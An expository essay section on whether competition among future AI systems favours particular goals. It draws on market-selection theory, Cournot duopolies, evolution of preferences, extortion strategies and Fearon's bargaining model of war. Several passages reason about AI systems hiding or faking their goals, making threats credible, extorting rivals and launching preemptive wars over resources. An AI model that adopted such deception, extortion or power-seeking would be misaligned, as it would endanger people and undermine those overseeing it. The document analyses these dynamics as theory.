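The closest thing to a formal test of the assumption comes from economics. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) begins with a remark that Armen Alchian made in 1950. Alchian thought that the firms that survive are those that actually make profits, whatever reasoning or motives led to those profits. If he was right, a paperclip company run by someone who loves paperclips is as likely to survive as one run by someone who loves money, provided the two companies earn the same profits.

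Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, asked which traders would survive in the very long run. They proved that in certain markets, a trader's survival depends only on its patience and beliefs. A trader's patience is its discount factor, *β*, a number between 0 and 1 by which it multiplies the value of consuming something one period later. A trader with a *β* of 0.99 values a benefit in the next period at 99% of the same benefit now.

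In Blume and Easley (2008), *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, they combine the two traits in a survival index. Suppose that one of several events happens in each period, that event *x* has a true probability of *p*(*x*), and that the trader believes its probability is *q*(*x*). The trader's index is

log *β* − Σ *p*(*x*) log( *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*) )

where the sum runs over all the possible events. The sum is zero if the trader's beliefs are exactly right, and grows as they get further from the truth. Any trader whose index is lower than somebody else's eventually vanishes, meaning that the amount it consumes falls towards zero.

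The proof of this version relies on several assumptions:

- There is a fixed number of traders, who live for ever and trade a single good.
- Markets are complete, which means that traders can buy and sell claims on every possible future event.
- The total supply of the good stays between a fixed floor and a fixed ceiling.
- Each trader values extra consumption, but values it less the more it already has. As its consumption approaches zero, the value of a little more rises without limit.
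- No trader considers an event impossible if it can happen.
- The probabilities are the same in every period, and past events don't affect them.

A cautious trader and a bold one with the same patience and beliefs have the same index, because the index does not depend on how much a trader values different amounts of consumption.

The effect of patience is easiest to see in traders with logarithmic utility, for whom doubling their consumption is always worth the same amount. Such a trader consumes a fraction 1 − *β* of its wealth in each period and invests the rest. Suppose that two of them have the same accurate beliefs, but one has a discount factor of 0.99 and the other 0.98. The less patient trader's wealth, as a proportion of the other's, is multiplied by 0.98/0.99 in every period. If they start equal, then after 100 periods the proportion is

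(0.98 / 0.99)^100 ≈ 0.36

and after 500 periods it is below 1%.

Mistaken beliefs can do even more damage. If a fair coin is tossed each period, a trader who thinks heads has a 60% chance loses about 0.020 from its index. This is twice the difference in index between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, so an impatient trader with accurate beliefs would outlast a patient one who was wrong about the coin.

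This supports the reply on behalf of the paperclip maximiser, as long as consumption can stand for spending on whatever a trader ultimately wants. A patient paperclip maximiser with accurate beliefs would survive, and one that insisted on making paperclips early would fall behind. Traders do have to revise their beliefs. Blume and Easley found that, other things being equal, traders do better if they learn from evidence by Bayes' rule and don't start by ruling out the truth. They also found that traders who consider a narrower range of theories do better because they learn faster. They found no similar advantage in changing what one wants.

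However, a trader that vanishes hasn't necessarily made a mistake. The trader with a discount factor of 0.98 could have saved as much as its rival and kept pace. It chose to consume more in the early periods because it cares more about them. An impatient paperclip maximiser could likewise copy the winning strategy, but it would be worse off by its own standards.

Having the highest index doesn't guarantee survival either. *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows that when several traders tie for the highest index and more than three events are possible in each period, a trader whose beliefs lie in the middle of the others' can still vanish.

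The limits on the total supply matter more for a contest between AI systems, which might expand for a very long time. When the supply grows fast enough, the shape of a trader's utility function does affect its survival. In one common family of functions, utility is proportional to consumption raised to the power *δ*, with *δ* below 1. Blume and Easley find that for these functions, growth adds *δ* times the growth rate to the index. Logarithmic utility corresponds to a *δ* of 0, while an agent for which the billionth paperclip is nearly as good as the first has a *δ* close to 1. In an economy that grows by 1% per period, that agent has an advantage of nearly 0.01 over the logarithmic trader, about as large as the advantage of a discount factor of 0.99 over one of 0.98. This happens because an agent that quickly gets less benefit from extra consumption will spend early if it expects to be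 rich later. Most people's preferences are more like this, so growth favours the paperclip maximiser's preferences over theirs.

The result can also fail if markets are incomplete. For example, some traders might be irrationally optimistic about an asset and push up its price. Traders with accurate beliefs then find saving less attractive, consume more of their wealth and eventually vanish from the market. The models also assume that nobody can seize what another trader owns, so the theorem supports the strategy-stealing assumption only among agents that respect each other's property.

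### When a goal gives its holder an advantage

In his July 2025 talk in San Francisco, "Can goodness compete?", Carlsmith looked for ways the assumption could fail even if people had solved the technical alignment problem. He imagined AI assistants that earn, fight and defend on people's behalf as well as any AI system can, then hand over whatever they gain. Human labour would be worth very little, but human values could still guide the future if holding them didn't put people at a disadvantage. He set aside wasteful races that every competitor would like to avoid, since the competitors might agree to stop them, and focused on values that help or hinder whoever holds them.

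His main example is the locust. A paperclip maximiser that reaches a new galaxy wants to keep most of the matter to make into paperclips. A locust might burn the whole galaxy to travel to the next one 1% faster. The paperclip maximiser could do the same, but then it would have nothing left to make paperclips from. It also cannot make a deal with the locust to stop the burning, because the locust values burning for its own sake.

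The locust has a fixed goal, as does the intelligence-seeking system that Land expects to win. If the locust beats a paperclip maximiser, the distinction between fixed and changing goals can't explain the result, because both agents have fixed goals.

It isn't clear that the locust would win. Some people Carlsmith has talked to expect all the competitors to reach about the same maximum speed, in which case burning more would gain the locust little. They also expect defending a galaxy to be easier than attacking one. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident they are. If attack were easier, other agents would have to keep building weapons to protect themselves, and they couldn't persuade a locust to disarm because it would like weapons too.

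A commenter on the talk put the chance that defence dominates in most respects at perhaps 80%, and concluded that leaving locusts completely unchecked would lose about 20% of the value of the future. This calculation assumes that locusts would ruin everything if attack were easier than defence, and almost nothing if defence were easier. But when defence is easy, whoever reaches a galaxy first can keep it, so a small advantage in speed could matter more. The commenter also worried that a race to launch space probes would disadvantage agents who wanted to think first, and that an agent with few resources might set off vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a more stable state that would destroy everything it reached.

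Strong defences would protect any agent that had already settled somewhere, whatever its goals. They would make locusts less dangerous, but they would also prevent competition from eliminating paperclip maximisers.

Carlsmith also argues that an agent that refuses to lie, cheat or steal has fewer strategies to choose from than one that will do anything. The most competitive methods might also involve suffering or tyranny, which a good agent would count as a loss in itself. Carlsmith points out that the evidence of free societies outcompeting dictatorships, which people sometimes cite in reply, covers only about a century and a few of the possible political systems. Agents without scruples, such as the paperclip maximiser, therefore have an advantage. An agent with changing goals would share it only if its current goals were equally unscrupulous.

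The need to protect vulnerable people is a similar handicap. A system whose goal is human flourishing must defend people against its enemies' threats, and people need air, food and a narrow range of temperatures to survive. Christiano suggested that in an extreme case the system could put people into cold storage and revive them later, though he thought most people would hate this and that it would almost certainly be unnecessary. He also pointed out that machines depend on complicated infrastructure, which might be as easy to attack. Any handicap from protecting people does not depend on whether a system's goal is fixed. A system with the fixed goal of making paperclips has nobody to protect, and neither does one that drifts from one inhuman goal to another.

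Agents that reflect less might also gain an advantage. Carlsmith imagines an agent whose strategy causes a great deal of suffering, and which would be appalled if it stopped to think, but never does. Some of the flexible agents that optimists have in mind would be at a disadvantage, because asking whether a goal is worth pursuing is one of the main ways an agent comes to change it. While a flexible agent is considering that question, a paperclip maximiser with no doubts can already be launching probes. Thinking about facts and plans is different, because accurate beliefs help an agent with any goal.

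### Not caring about drift

Indifference to value drift is the failure on Carlsmith's list that most clearly favours changing goals. An agent that doesn't mind what its future self or its successors want doesn't need to use resources to keep its goals the same, as other agents do. A paperclip maximiser cannot copy this strategy without risking that its future self or its successors will stop wanting paperclips.

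Blume and Easley's model has no agents whose goals change, but a small extension suggests how much this could matter. Take a trader with logarithmic utility, accurate beliefs and a discount factor of 0.99. In every period there is a 1% chance that its goal will be replaced by one it now considers worthless. If it judges the future by its present goal, it values wealth in the next period at 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%, of wealth now. It therefore saves almost exactly as little as the trader with a discount factor of 0.98. If it faces the same risk and reasons the same way under each new goal, after 100 periods it will have about 37% of the wealth of an otherwise identical rival whose goal is secure.

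An unstable goal is therefore a serious handicap for an agent that cares about drift. The agent would grow faster if it could secure its goal for less than 1% of its wealth per period. Storing and checking a goal might take far less. If it took 0.1%, then after 100 periods a secure paperclip maximiser would still have about 90% of the wealth of an agent that was indifferent to drift.

The indifferent agent does best in this comparison because it neither guards its goal nor saves less for fear of losing it. But this advantage comes from not caring whether its goals change, and it would have the same advantage if they never did. If they do change, it might become impatient, or come to want something that uses up its resources. Among many such agents, those that happened to drift towards patience and growth would come to own the most, so drift could turn ordinary agents into locusts. Carlsmith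 describes a similar pressure, in which agents that start to value power or resources for their own sake gain an advantage and selection spreads the trait.

Carlsmith admitted that his test of the assumption was "a little cheat-sy", because he could choose whichever rival would do best against good values. With that much choice, it would be very surprising if no possible goal gave its holder an advantage. He found some hope in the idea that real competition might never produce the most dangerous goals. He noted that a bad agent, too, could have moral constraints or vulnerable people to protect.

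He also doubted that all competitors could be ranked on a single scale. A shark beats a gorilla in the water but loses to it on land. If the best goal likewise depended on the circumstances, an agent that could change its goals might beat every agent that could not. But an agent that reliably adopted whichever goal would bring it the most power would be choosing all its goals by one unchanging standard, and would be hard to tell apart from a locust.

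## When rivals can see an agent's goals

The strategy-stealing argument assumes that rivals respond only to what an agent does. If so, a paperclip maximiser that acts exactly like a power-seeking system gets what that system would have got. But rivals might read an agent's code or infer its goals from its past conduct. They would then respond to its goals as well as its actions, and the agent could gain or lose influence simply because of what it wants.

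Omohundro argued that advanced systems would protect their utility functions, but he made an exception for cases where an agent can show its goals to a rival. An agent might give itself a desire for revenge, even if taking revenge would leave it worse off, and then reveal the change to an opponent. If the opponent believes the change is real, it may decide not to attack, which would serve the agent's original goals.

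Promises can fail for the same reason as threats. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a system that promises a woman named Alice a reward if she treats it well. Once she has done so, the system gains nothing by giving her the reward, so it won't. Alice can foresee this, so the promise gives her no reason to treat the system well. A threat to punish her is no more believable, because punishing her would use up resources after she had already treated the system badly. If the system visibly changed its goals so that it hated breaking its word, Alice could believe both the promise and the threat.

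Miller and his co-authors think an agent will normally rewrite its final goal only when three conditions hold:

- It expects the change to turn out better by the standard of its old goal.
- It cares how other agents will treat it.
- Other agents can see its goal, at least in part.

An agent can meet the condition about its old goal because some results depend on the goal itself, not only on behaviour. If only behaviour mattered, a paperclip maximiser could adopt whatever behaviour led to more paperclips and keep its goal. But suppose a villain with a brain scanner will destroy everything an agent values unless it comes to want something else. The scanner would detect the agent's real goal however closely it imitated an agent with other goals.

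### How far competition would change a goal

Miller and colleagues expect an agent's changes to its goal to depend on its rivals. A system far more powerful than all others has no need to care what they think of it, so it keeps its goal. A system with a few strong rivals makes some changes, which probably depend on how intelligent it is. In the most severe competition, a system that does slightly worse than comparable systems is unlikely to survive. Miller and colleagues first wrote that a system facing such competition "will abandon almost its entire original utility function" for one suited to survival, and later added that this would happen under certain plausible conditions.

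They present this as a counterexample to the orthogonality thesis, if the thesis is meant to hold in every environment. They accept a weaker version, in which each combination of intelligence and goal is possible in at least one environment. They therefore agree with Bostrom that a paperclip maximiser with no serious rivals is possible.

In their model of severe competition, each system meets a random partner every day. Partners can reliably cooperate only by showing each other goals that commit them to it. Each system gives a fraction *p* of the weight in its utility function to influencing other agents in this way, and 1 − *p* to everything else it wants. A higher *p* brings in more resources. If many systems are struggling to get the resources they need to survive, those with a low *p* die first, and *p* gradually rises towards 1 among the survivors. The systems could all keep more of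 their original goals if they agreed on a maximum for *p*, but each would fear that the others were cheating.

The paperclip maximiser would probably still care a little about paperclips, because it accepted each change to its goals expecting more paperclips as a result. There might also be no single best goal. If aggressive systems do well against passive ones but badly against each other, a population could settle into a mixture of the two.

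Most of this depends on the assumption that falling slightly behind is fatal. In the earlier growth model, where agents didn't attack each other, an agent could keep most of its weight on paperclips, fall somewhat behind and still survive. And if competition forced systems towards a single best goal, the survivors would have to keep that goal at least until conditions changed, as they would with the goal that Land expects to win.

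### Two firms that make paperclips

A simple market shows how much a visible goal can be worth. Firms A and B make identical paperclips. The price is 100 minus the firms' total output, and each paperclip costs 10 to make. Each firm knows what the other wants, and they choose their outputs at the same time.

If A makes *x* paperclips and B makes *y*, A's profit is

(100 − *x* − *y* − 10)*x* = (90 − *x* − *y*)*x*

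which is highest when *x* = (90 − *y*)/2. If B also wants only profit, it chooses *y* = (90 − *x*)/2. Both conditions hold when each firm makes 30 paperclips. The price is then 40, and each firm earns 900.

Now suppose that A's owner values each paperclip made at 22.5 on top of the profit. A behaves as though its margin were 22.5 higher, so it chooses *x* = (112.5 − *y*)/2. B still wants only profit, but it knows what A wants and expects A to make more paperclips. As a result, A makes 45 and B cuts back to 22.5.

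| Value placed on each papercl­ip made | A's output | B's output | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm values output | 30 | 30 | 40 | 900 | 900 |
| A values it at 22.5, B at nothing | 45 | 22.5 | 32.5 | 1,012.5 | 506.25 |
| A values it at 18, B at nothing | 42 | 24 | 34 | 1,008 | 576 |
| Both value it at 18 | 36 | 36 | 28 | 648 | 648 |

The profits in the table count only money, so A earns more money by also caring about paperclips. A firm that cared only about profit could make 45 paperclips too, but it might earn less. If B took it for an ordinary profit maximiser and made 30, the price would fall to 25 and A would earn only 675. The strategy-stealing assumption therefore fails here, and the firm that cares about paperclips has the advantage.

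B has the same opportunity. If A values output at *s* a unit and B values it at *t*, A's profit works out as

(90 + 2*s* − *t*)(90 − *s* − *t*) / 9

and the most profitable value of *s* is (90 − *t*)/4. This gives 22.5 when B wants only profit. When each firm has the most profitable goal given the other's, both value output at 18 and each earns 648. Both would be better off if neither cared about output, but a firm that gave up caring on its own would see its profit fall to 576.

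The firms' customers gain, because the price falls from 40 to 28. But they gain only because the firms compete by making something customers want. If the firms competed by building weapons, the same logic could leave everybody else worse off.

### Which goals selection would keep

Nobody needs to choose a goal deliberately for this to happen. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, study a large population whose members meet in random pairs and play a game much like this one. Those who earn more become more common. In their version, players with a bias overestimate the return on their own output, which leads them to the same choices as valuing output for its own sake. If every level of bias within a certain range is present at the start, the population converges on

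*b*²*α* / (4 + 2*b* − *b*²)

where *α* is 90 in the paperclip example and *b* measures how strongly one firm's output lowers the other's price. If *b* is 0, the firms don't affect each other and the bias disappears. If *b* is a half, the surviving bias is about 4.7. Their proof requires *b* to be below 1, and as *b* approaches 1 the bias approaches the 18 in the table.

This seems to contradict Blume and Easley, who found that markets favour traders with accurate beliefs. But their traders respond to market prices and not to each other's known beliefs, so one trader's mistaken optimism can't frighten off the others.

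The advantage extends beyond pairs of firms. In *What to maximize if you must*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) prove that in almost every game of the kind they consider, and for almost every way of distorting a player's goal, some amount of distortion benefits that player if the other players can see it. Players in these games choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how much to produce. The argument doesn't automatically carry over to games with only a few options.

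The proof relies on the fact that a small distortion has a tiny direct cost. Suppose firm A values each paperclip at 1. It makes slightly more than the profit-maximizing number of paperclips, which would cost it about 0.4 if B didn't react. But B reacts by making a third of a paperclip less, which raises the price and brings A about 10.2, for a net gain of nearly 9.8. A large enough distortion would cost more than it gained, which is why A does best to value each paperclip at 22.5.

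Which distortion helps a player depends on the game. Heifetz and colleagues find that moderate altruism takes over when each player's efforts help the other, and moderate spite takes over when they hurt the other. In their model, if *b* is −0.4, so that each player's output benefits the other, the players who survive care about the other's payoff a quarter as much as their own. This is hopeful for anyone who wants competition to produce systems that care about others, but the altruism benefits the altruist because the other player responds by doing more. People who had nothing to offer a superintelligence couldn't respond in a way that rewarded it for caring about them.

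None of the players in these models changes its own goal. The population changes because some goals lead to higher payoffs than others. An agent that could rewrite itself might reach the winning goal without waiting for selection, but a fixed-goal agent that started with that goal would do just as well.

A paperclip maximiser might also get the benefit without changing its own goal. Heifetz and colleagues point out that a player can gain by hiring a delegate with different preferences. A paperclip maximiser could build a separate system that hates breaking promises and send it to deal with Alice. The maximiser would have to give this delegate real control over the reward, or Alice would worry that the maximiser would overrule it.

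### What happens when goals are hard to see

All these gains shrink when rivals see each other's goals less often. In the two-firm model, suppose the firms see each other's goals in a fraction *v* of their encounters and know only the population's mix of goals in the rest. Heifetz and colleagues' formula then gives a surviving bias of 180*v*/(9 + *v*), with *α* at 90 and *b* taken to its limit of 1. The bias is 18 if goals are always visible, about 9.5 if they are visible in half of encounters and about 2 if they are visible in a tenth. If goals are never visible, only profit maximisers survive.

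In *Evolution of Preferences*, Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) find that when goals are visible, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no player could get more without another getting less. When goals are invisible, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only its own action.

By that standard, the firms that earn 648 each shouldn't be stable, since they could earn 1,012.5 each by making 22.5 paperclips apiece. The two results differ because Heifetz and colleagues allow only one kind of bias in their two-firm model, whereas Dekel and colleagues allow every possible preference, in games with a limited number of actions. Some of those preferences let newcomers use what theorists call a secret handshake. A newcomer firm would make 36 paperclips when it met an established firm, and earn 648 like everybody else. When two newcomers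 met, each would make 22.5 and earn 1,012.5, so newcomers would spread.

Dekel and colleagues also show that much of this still holds when agents can see goals almost perfectly or hardly at all. An important exception is that an inefficient outcome that is stable when goals are invisible can become unstable if agents have even a very small chance of seeing them. So it may matter a great deal whether superintelligent systems can see each other's goals slightly or not at all. And an outcome that is efficient for the competing systems need not be good for people. The firms' efficient outcome, for example, would raise the price to 55.

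Agents may also try to prevent others from reading them. A summary on Omohundro's website, Self-Aware Systems (2009), describes a conflict in which each system makes its structure so complex that competitors waste resources trying to understand it. The summary calls this "Mutually Assured Distraction" and suggests that the waste would give the systems a reason to seek peaceful coexistence. Creating a hard problem is often much easier than solving one, so a weak system might be able to keep a strong one from understanding it.

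Miller and colleagues think hiding goals would be difficult. An agent's actions reveal its preferences, so to mislead observers it would have to act against its own interests. A system spread over light years would also have to store its code in many places and coordinate the deception between them. They also expect that agents seeking others' trust will make their goals easier to read. The same system could have reason to publish the part of its goals that makes its threats believable and hide whatever would help an enemy plan an attack.

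### When it pays not to adapt

The firm that makes 45 paperclips gains because B adapts to it. Heifetz and colleagues credit the underlying idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, who saw that an agent can gain by visibly limiting its own freedom to adapt. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so an enemy that was counting on a retreat may decide not to attack.

For example, two agents bargaining over how to split $100 both get nothing if they can't agree. If one visibly won't accept less than $80, an adaptable opponent will take the remaining $20, since that is better than nothing. But two agents that both insist on $80 will get nothing, so stubbornness works best for an agent that is the only stubborn one, or the first to make its stubbornness known.

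Refusing to adapt can also be a defence. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, point out that models like the two-firm one usually assume players make their best response to each other's goals. They add players that commit to a single action whatever the other player wants. Suppose firm B visibly commits to making 30 paperclips. If A still values output at 22.5, it makes 41.25 and earns about 773, less than the 900 it would earn if it wanted only profit. B earns 562.5, compared with 506.25 if it had adapted. A has no reason to want anything except profit when B ignores A's goal.

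In a single game, these committed players have a further advantage, because always doing the same thing takes less thought than working out the best response to each opponent. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that if this extra thought reduces a player's payoff at all, only the player that commits to the ordinary equilibrium action is evolutionarily stable. In the two-firm example, this is the player that always makes 30.

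The result can reverse when agents have to play several different games. A committed player then needs a separate action for each game, whereas a player with a goal can work out what to do in all of them. DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated groups of ten players over 30 rounds, with two versions of a game. When separate actions were hard enough to learn, the players usually ended up with a single goal that included some altruism or spite. But when 90% of their encounters used the harmful version, they became spiteful and their combined payoff was close to the lowest the researchers observed.

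The simulations suggest that fixed actions would generally serve a superintelligence badly, because it would meet a huge variety of situations. It could still commit to a fixed action in the few contests that mattered most. But a paperclip maximiser has a fixed goal, not a fixed action, so a committed rival can exploit it too, unless the maximiser makes its own commitments.

### Extortion

The physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson found a case of this in 2012, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Press and Dyson discovered strategies that fix the relationship between the players' long-run scores, whatever the opponent does. With an extortion factor of 3, the extorter's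 average score exceeds 1 by three times as much as its opponent's does.

One such strategy uses only the result of the previous round:

| What happened last round | Chance that the extorter cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

The opponent can raise its own score only by raising the extorter's by three times as much. If it keeps adjusting its behaviour to score more, it will tend to end up cooperating in every round. The extorter then cooperates in 7/11 of rounds, which gives

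extorter: (7 × 3 + 4 × 5) / 11 ≈ 3.73

opponent: (7 × 3 + 4 × 0) / 11 ≈ 1.91

Both would have scored 3 if they had always cooperated. The opponent loses out because it adapts and the extorter doesn't.

An opponent that recognizes the extortion can refuse to go along with it by defecting in every round. Both players then soon score 1 a round. The opponent gives up 0.91 points a round and the extorter gives up 2.73, so the extorter has more to lose. The contest then resembles the split of $100, and the player that can convince the other it won't back down wins.

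Extorters do badly in a large evolving population because they meet each other, and then both score only 1. In a population of extorters, a lone player that always cooperated would score 1.91, and its descendants would spread. Extorters also struggle to invade a population that can defend itself, such as one that plays tit-for-tat, copying the opponent's last move. Tit-for-tat players score 3 with each other, while an extorter among them scores only 1.

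How well an extorter does relative to its rivals depends on the number of players. The strategy win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after scoring 5 or 3 and switches after scoring 1 or 0. Against the extorter in the table, it averages about 1.45, while the extorter averages about 2.36. But players using win-stay, lose-shift score 3 with each other. If a single extorter joins a group of three or more of them, and everyone plays everyone else equally often, the extorter averages less than they do.

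| Players in the group | Extorter's average | Average of each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.36 | 1.45 |
| 3 | 2.36 | 2.23 |
| 4 | 2.36 | 2.48 |
| 100 | 2.36 | 2.98 |

The extorter scores higher than the others in a group of two or three, but lower in a group of four or more. It would always score more by cooperating, so extortion makes sense here only if the aim is to outscore the others. That might be the aim in a contest to disarm all rivals. Extortion could therefore succeed among two or three superintelligences but die out among hundreds.

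### Trusting an agent that can rewrite its goals

An agent that can rewrite its goals can adopt one that makes its promises believable, but others may reasonably wonder whether it will rewrite its goals again. Miller and colleagues argue that this ability makes an agent's good reputation weaker evidence of how it will behave. People often keep promises because they would lose future business by breaking them. An agent that could cheat Alice today and visibly make itself honest tomorrow would have less to lose by cheating.

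If everybody knew that an agent could use the same ability to make itself unable to lie, they would be suspicious if it didn't. Yet being unable to lie can be a disadvantage. Suppose an agent has to defend a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker that knows the castle is weak will destroy it, one that knows it is strong will leave, and one that is unsure will only raid the fields. An agent that cannot lie will announce that its castle is strong whenever this is true, so its silence reveals weakness and it loses the castle half the time. Attackers won't believe an agent known for lying, so they stay unsure and only raid its fields. If the castle is worth 100 and a raid does 20 in damage, the honest agent loses 50 on average and the liar loses 20.

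Even a sincere change of goal might not last. Before changing, an agent could hide a program in its own code that would later restore its old goal. Its new self wouldn't want the old goal back, so it would have to search for the program, and its partners would worry that it had missed something. These precautions use up resources and make changing goals less attractive.

An agent also has reason to worry about where a series of goal changes will lead. Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each adopts a goal that gives equal weight to both products. A third system, which wants more thumbtacks and no paperclips, then threatens war unless the allies adopt its goal. They might agree, because under their new goal the extra thumbtacks they could make in peace might outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The original paperclip maximiser would then want to get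 rid of paperclips, having accepted both changes voluntarily.

The paperclip maximiser could protect itself by making sure, when it first changed its goal, that it would refuse any later change that was bad for paperclips. But its partner, which wants thumbtacks, might object, because if the old goal still influences which changes are acceptable, it might one day provide a reason to drop thumbtacks. The partner would prefer a change that left the old goal with no influence, which is the kind of change the paperclip maximiser has most reason to fear.

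A fixed goal doesn't solve the problem by itself. If everyone knows that a paperclip maximiser will never want anything else, they also know that it will break any promise that stands in the way of more paperclips. A partner needs the agent to have a goal that includes keeping the promise, and some assurance that the agent can't remove that goal. An agent willing to rewrite its goals can adopt such a goal, but to provide the assurance it has to give up the freedom to rewrite that part of itself again.

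## Bargains and mergers between AI systems

If two systems could give each other that assurance, competition might no longer determine which goals survive. A paperclip maximiser and a rival whose goals change could divide the resources, promise not to attack each other, and each use its share as it liked. The paperclip maximiser would keep its goal for as long as the deal lasted, even if it would have lost a fight.

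The deal would have to cover future resources as well as present ones. If the two systems divided only what they had today, the one that grew faster could later demand new terms. Agreeing on shares of everything they ever acquire would remove most of the reward for outgrowing the other.

### The bargaining model of war

The political scientist Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational states fight when war destroys things that both sides want. His model can also apply to AI systems. Let A be the system with changing goals and B the paperclip maximiser, and suppose they are in dispute over a prize worth 1. If they fight, A takes the whole prize with probability *p* and otherwise B does. The war costs A an amount *a* and B an amount *b*, so fighting is worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B. An agreement that gives A a share *x* is better for both than fighting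 whenever

*p* − *a* < *x* < *p* + *b*

If A would win with probability 0.6 and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, then fighting is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. Every split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both.

A stronger rival gets a better deal, but the paperclip maximiser, B, still gets something. If changing goals raised A's chance of winning to 0.8, A's share would be between 0.7 and 0.9. B could end up with nothing only if A's chance reached 0.9, because fighting would then be worth nothing to it.

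Fearon assumes that the two sides can divide the prize and that neither prefers a gamble to a guaranteed share equal to the gamble's average. Suppose instead that A needs nearly all the resources for its plans, and so values a share *x* at *x*². It then needs a share of at least 0.71 to match what it expects from fighting, and B won't let it have more than 0.7. They could still hold a lottery that gives A everything with probability 0.6 and B everything otherwise. This would give each side the same chance of winning as a war, without the costs. Fearon mentions that Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families.

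### Why bargains fail

Even if there is always a deal that both sides would prefer to fighting, rational agents may still fight. Fearon finds two main reasons: the agents may hide what they know, and they may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal.

Hidden information matters because each side wants a good deal as well as peace. Suppose A thinks there is a 60% chance that war would cost B 0.3 and a 40% chance that it would cost B only 0.1. Assume too that B accepts any offer that is at least as good as fighting. If A demands 0.7, B accepts either way. If A demands 0.9, B accepts only if war would cost it 0.3. The larger demand gives A an average of

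0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74

so A makes it, and accepts a 40% chance of a war that a smaller demand would have prevented. B could announce that war would cost it very little, but it has reason to say this whether or not it is true. Fearon proves that in a similar game such announcements don't change the risk of war, provided A doesn't choose its demands at random.

Some information is also dangerous to reveal. Before the war of 1904, Japan knew far better than Russia how well its army could fight. Announcing this would have convinced nobody, and explaining its plans would have made winning harder. An AI system that had found a flaw in its rival's software would face the same problem, because the rival could fix the flaw once it was told. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) predicts that such reasons for secrecy will become a more important obstacle to bargains as AI systems become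 more capable.

Two AI systems may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain even when neither is hiding anything. Suppose system A would win a war with probability 0.75 if it attacked first, but only 0.45 if system B did. If fighting would also lose each of them the equivalent of 0.1 of what they are dividing, A will refrain from attacking only if its share is at least 0.65, and B only if A's share is at most 0.55. No split meets both conditions, so at least one of them would have reason to break any agreement, even though both would prefer many splits to war.

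A shift in power causes a similar problem. Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.6 this year and 0.9 from next year onwards, and that this year's use of the prize accounts for a tenth of its total value. From next year, fighting will be worth nothing to B, so A will be able to demand everything. Even if A lets B have the entire prize this year, B gets only 0.1 in total, whereas fighting now is worth 0.3, so B attacks now. Fearon points out that a declining state in this position fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked.

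This is a problem for the argument that competition will gradually eliminate paperclip maximisers. If a fixed goal makes a system fall steadily behind, and the system can foresee this, it has a reason to start a war while it still has a good chance of winning. A could prevent the war by handing over some of its computing power, so that its advantage never became too large. Fearon notes that European states sometimes let rivals make compensating gains for the same reason.

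*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adapts models of this kind to a state that is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage through AI. The state knows whether it would use the advantage to violate its rival's sovereignty, but the rival doesn't, so the state tries to signal restraint before the rival decides whether to attack. If the rival could see the state's goals, it would have to guess less, but it would still worry that those goals might change.

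### How changing goals make trust harder

In Fearon's examples of failed trust, each side knows exactly what the other wants, and neither side's motives ever change. An agent with changing goals adds another reason for distrust. Suppose that A and B agree on shares of 0.6 and 0.4, and that B dismantles its weapons. If there is a 25% chance that A will later come to want something that leads it to seize B's share, the deal is worth only

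0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3

to B, which is no better than fighting. If the chance is 40%, B needs a share of at least 0.5. If it is above 70%, even the whole prize isn't enough. A therefore has to pay more for peace because its goals might change.

The paperclip maximiser, B, would also break the deal if that led to more paperclips. But A can work out when this would happen and design the deal so that breaking it would never produce more paperclips. B can't do the same without knowing what A's goals will be in future. A fixed goal that others can see is therefore an advantage in bargaining, at least compared with a goal that changes unpredictably.

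### Reading each other's code

AI systems might be able to make deals binding in ways that states cannot. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. If neither player could do better by submitting a different program, the two programs form a program equilibrium.

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, with the same scores as in the extortion example, both players normally defect and score 1 each. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a program called CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots score 3 each. A player that replaced its CliqueBot with any other program would face defection and score at most 1, so neither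 player has a reason to switch.

CliqueBot would defect even against a copy of itself with one variable renamed. DupocBot avoids this problem by searching for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. No opponent can exploit it as long as its proofs are sound.

Two DupocBots cooperate if the maximum proof length is large enough, even though each needs proof that the other will cooperate before it cooperates itself. The explanation comes from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Roughly, if a system of logic can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then the system can prove the statement. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate. If a short enough proof of this existed, both programs would find it and cooperate. The condition in Löb's theorem therefore holds,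 and the proof exists.

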